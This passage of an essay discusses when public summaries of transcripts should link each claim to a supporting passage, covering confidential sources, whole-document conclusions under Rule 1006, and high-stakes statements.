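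Some sources have to stay confidential. A public summary can't link to a sealed transcript, and even a link labelled "interview 7" may reveal that someone talked. The office that publishes the summary could leave the links out and keep the full set in the restricted file. A reviewer with access would check each link and sign for the result. This is weaker than public links because outsiders would have to trust the reviewer. It is still better than keeping no record, since a judge or auditor could open the file if somebody challenged the summary.

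Requiring a supporting passage doesn't suit conclusions about a whole document. It would push writers to delete a useful sentence such as "Nobody raised safety concerns" or attach a meaningless link to it. A better approach, suggested by Rule 1006, is to give the other side the complete material and the method. For the claim about safety concerns, the summary could state who or what searched the transcript and for which terms. For "most speakers opposed the plan", it could include the table of speakers and their positions.

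Requiring supporting passages seems justified for statements that affect someone's rights or reputation or that people will act on, such as who said what, what a committee decided, dates, sums of money and conditions. These statements usually rest on one or two passages, so the requirement adds little work, and a mistake in one can do real harm. A rule for every sentence would be simpler to write, but reviewers would spend much of their time on sentences that nobody is likely to dispute.
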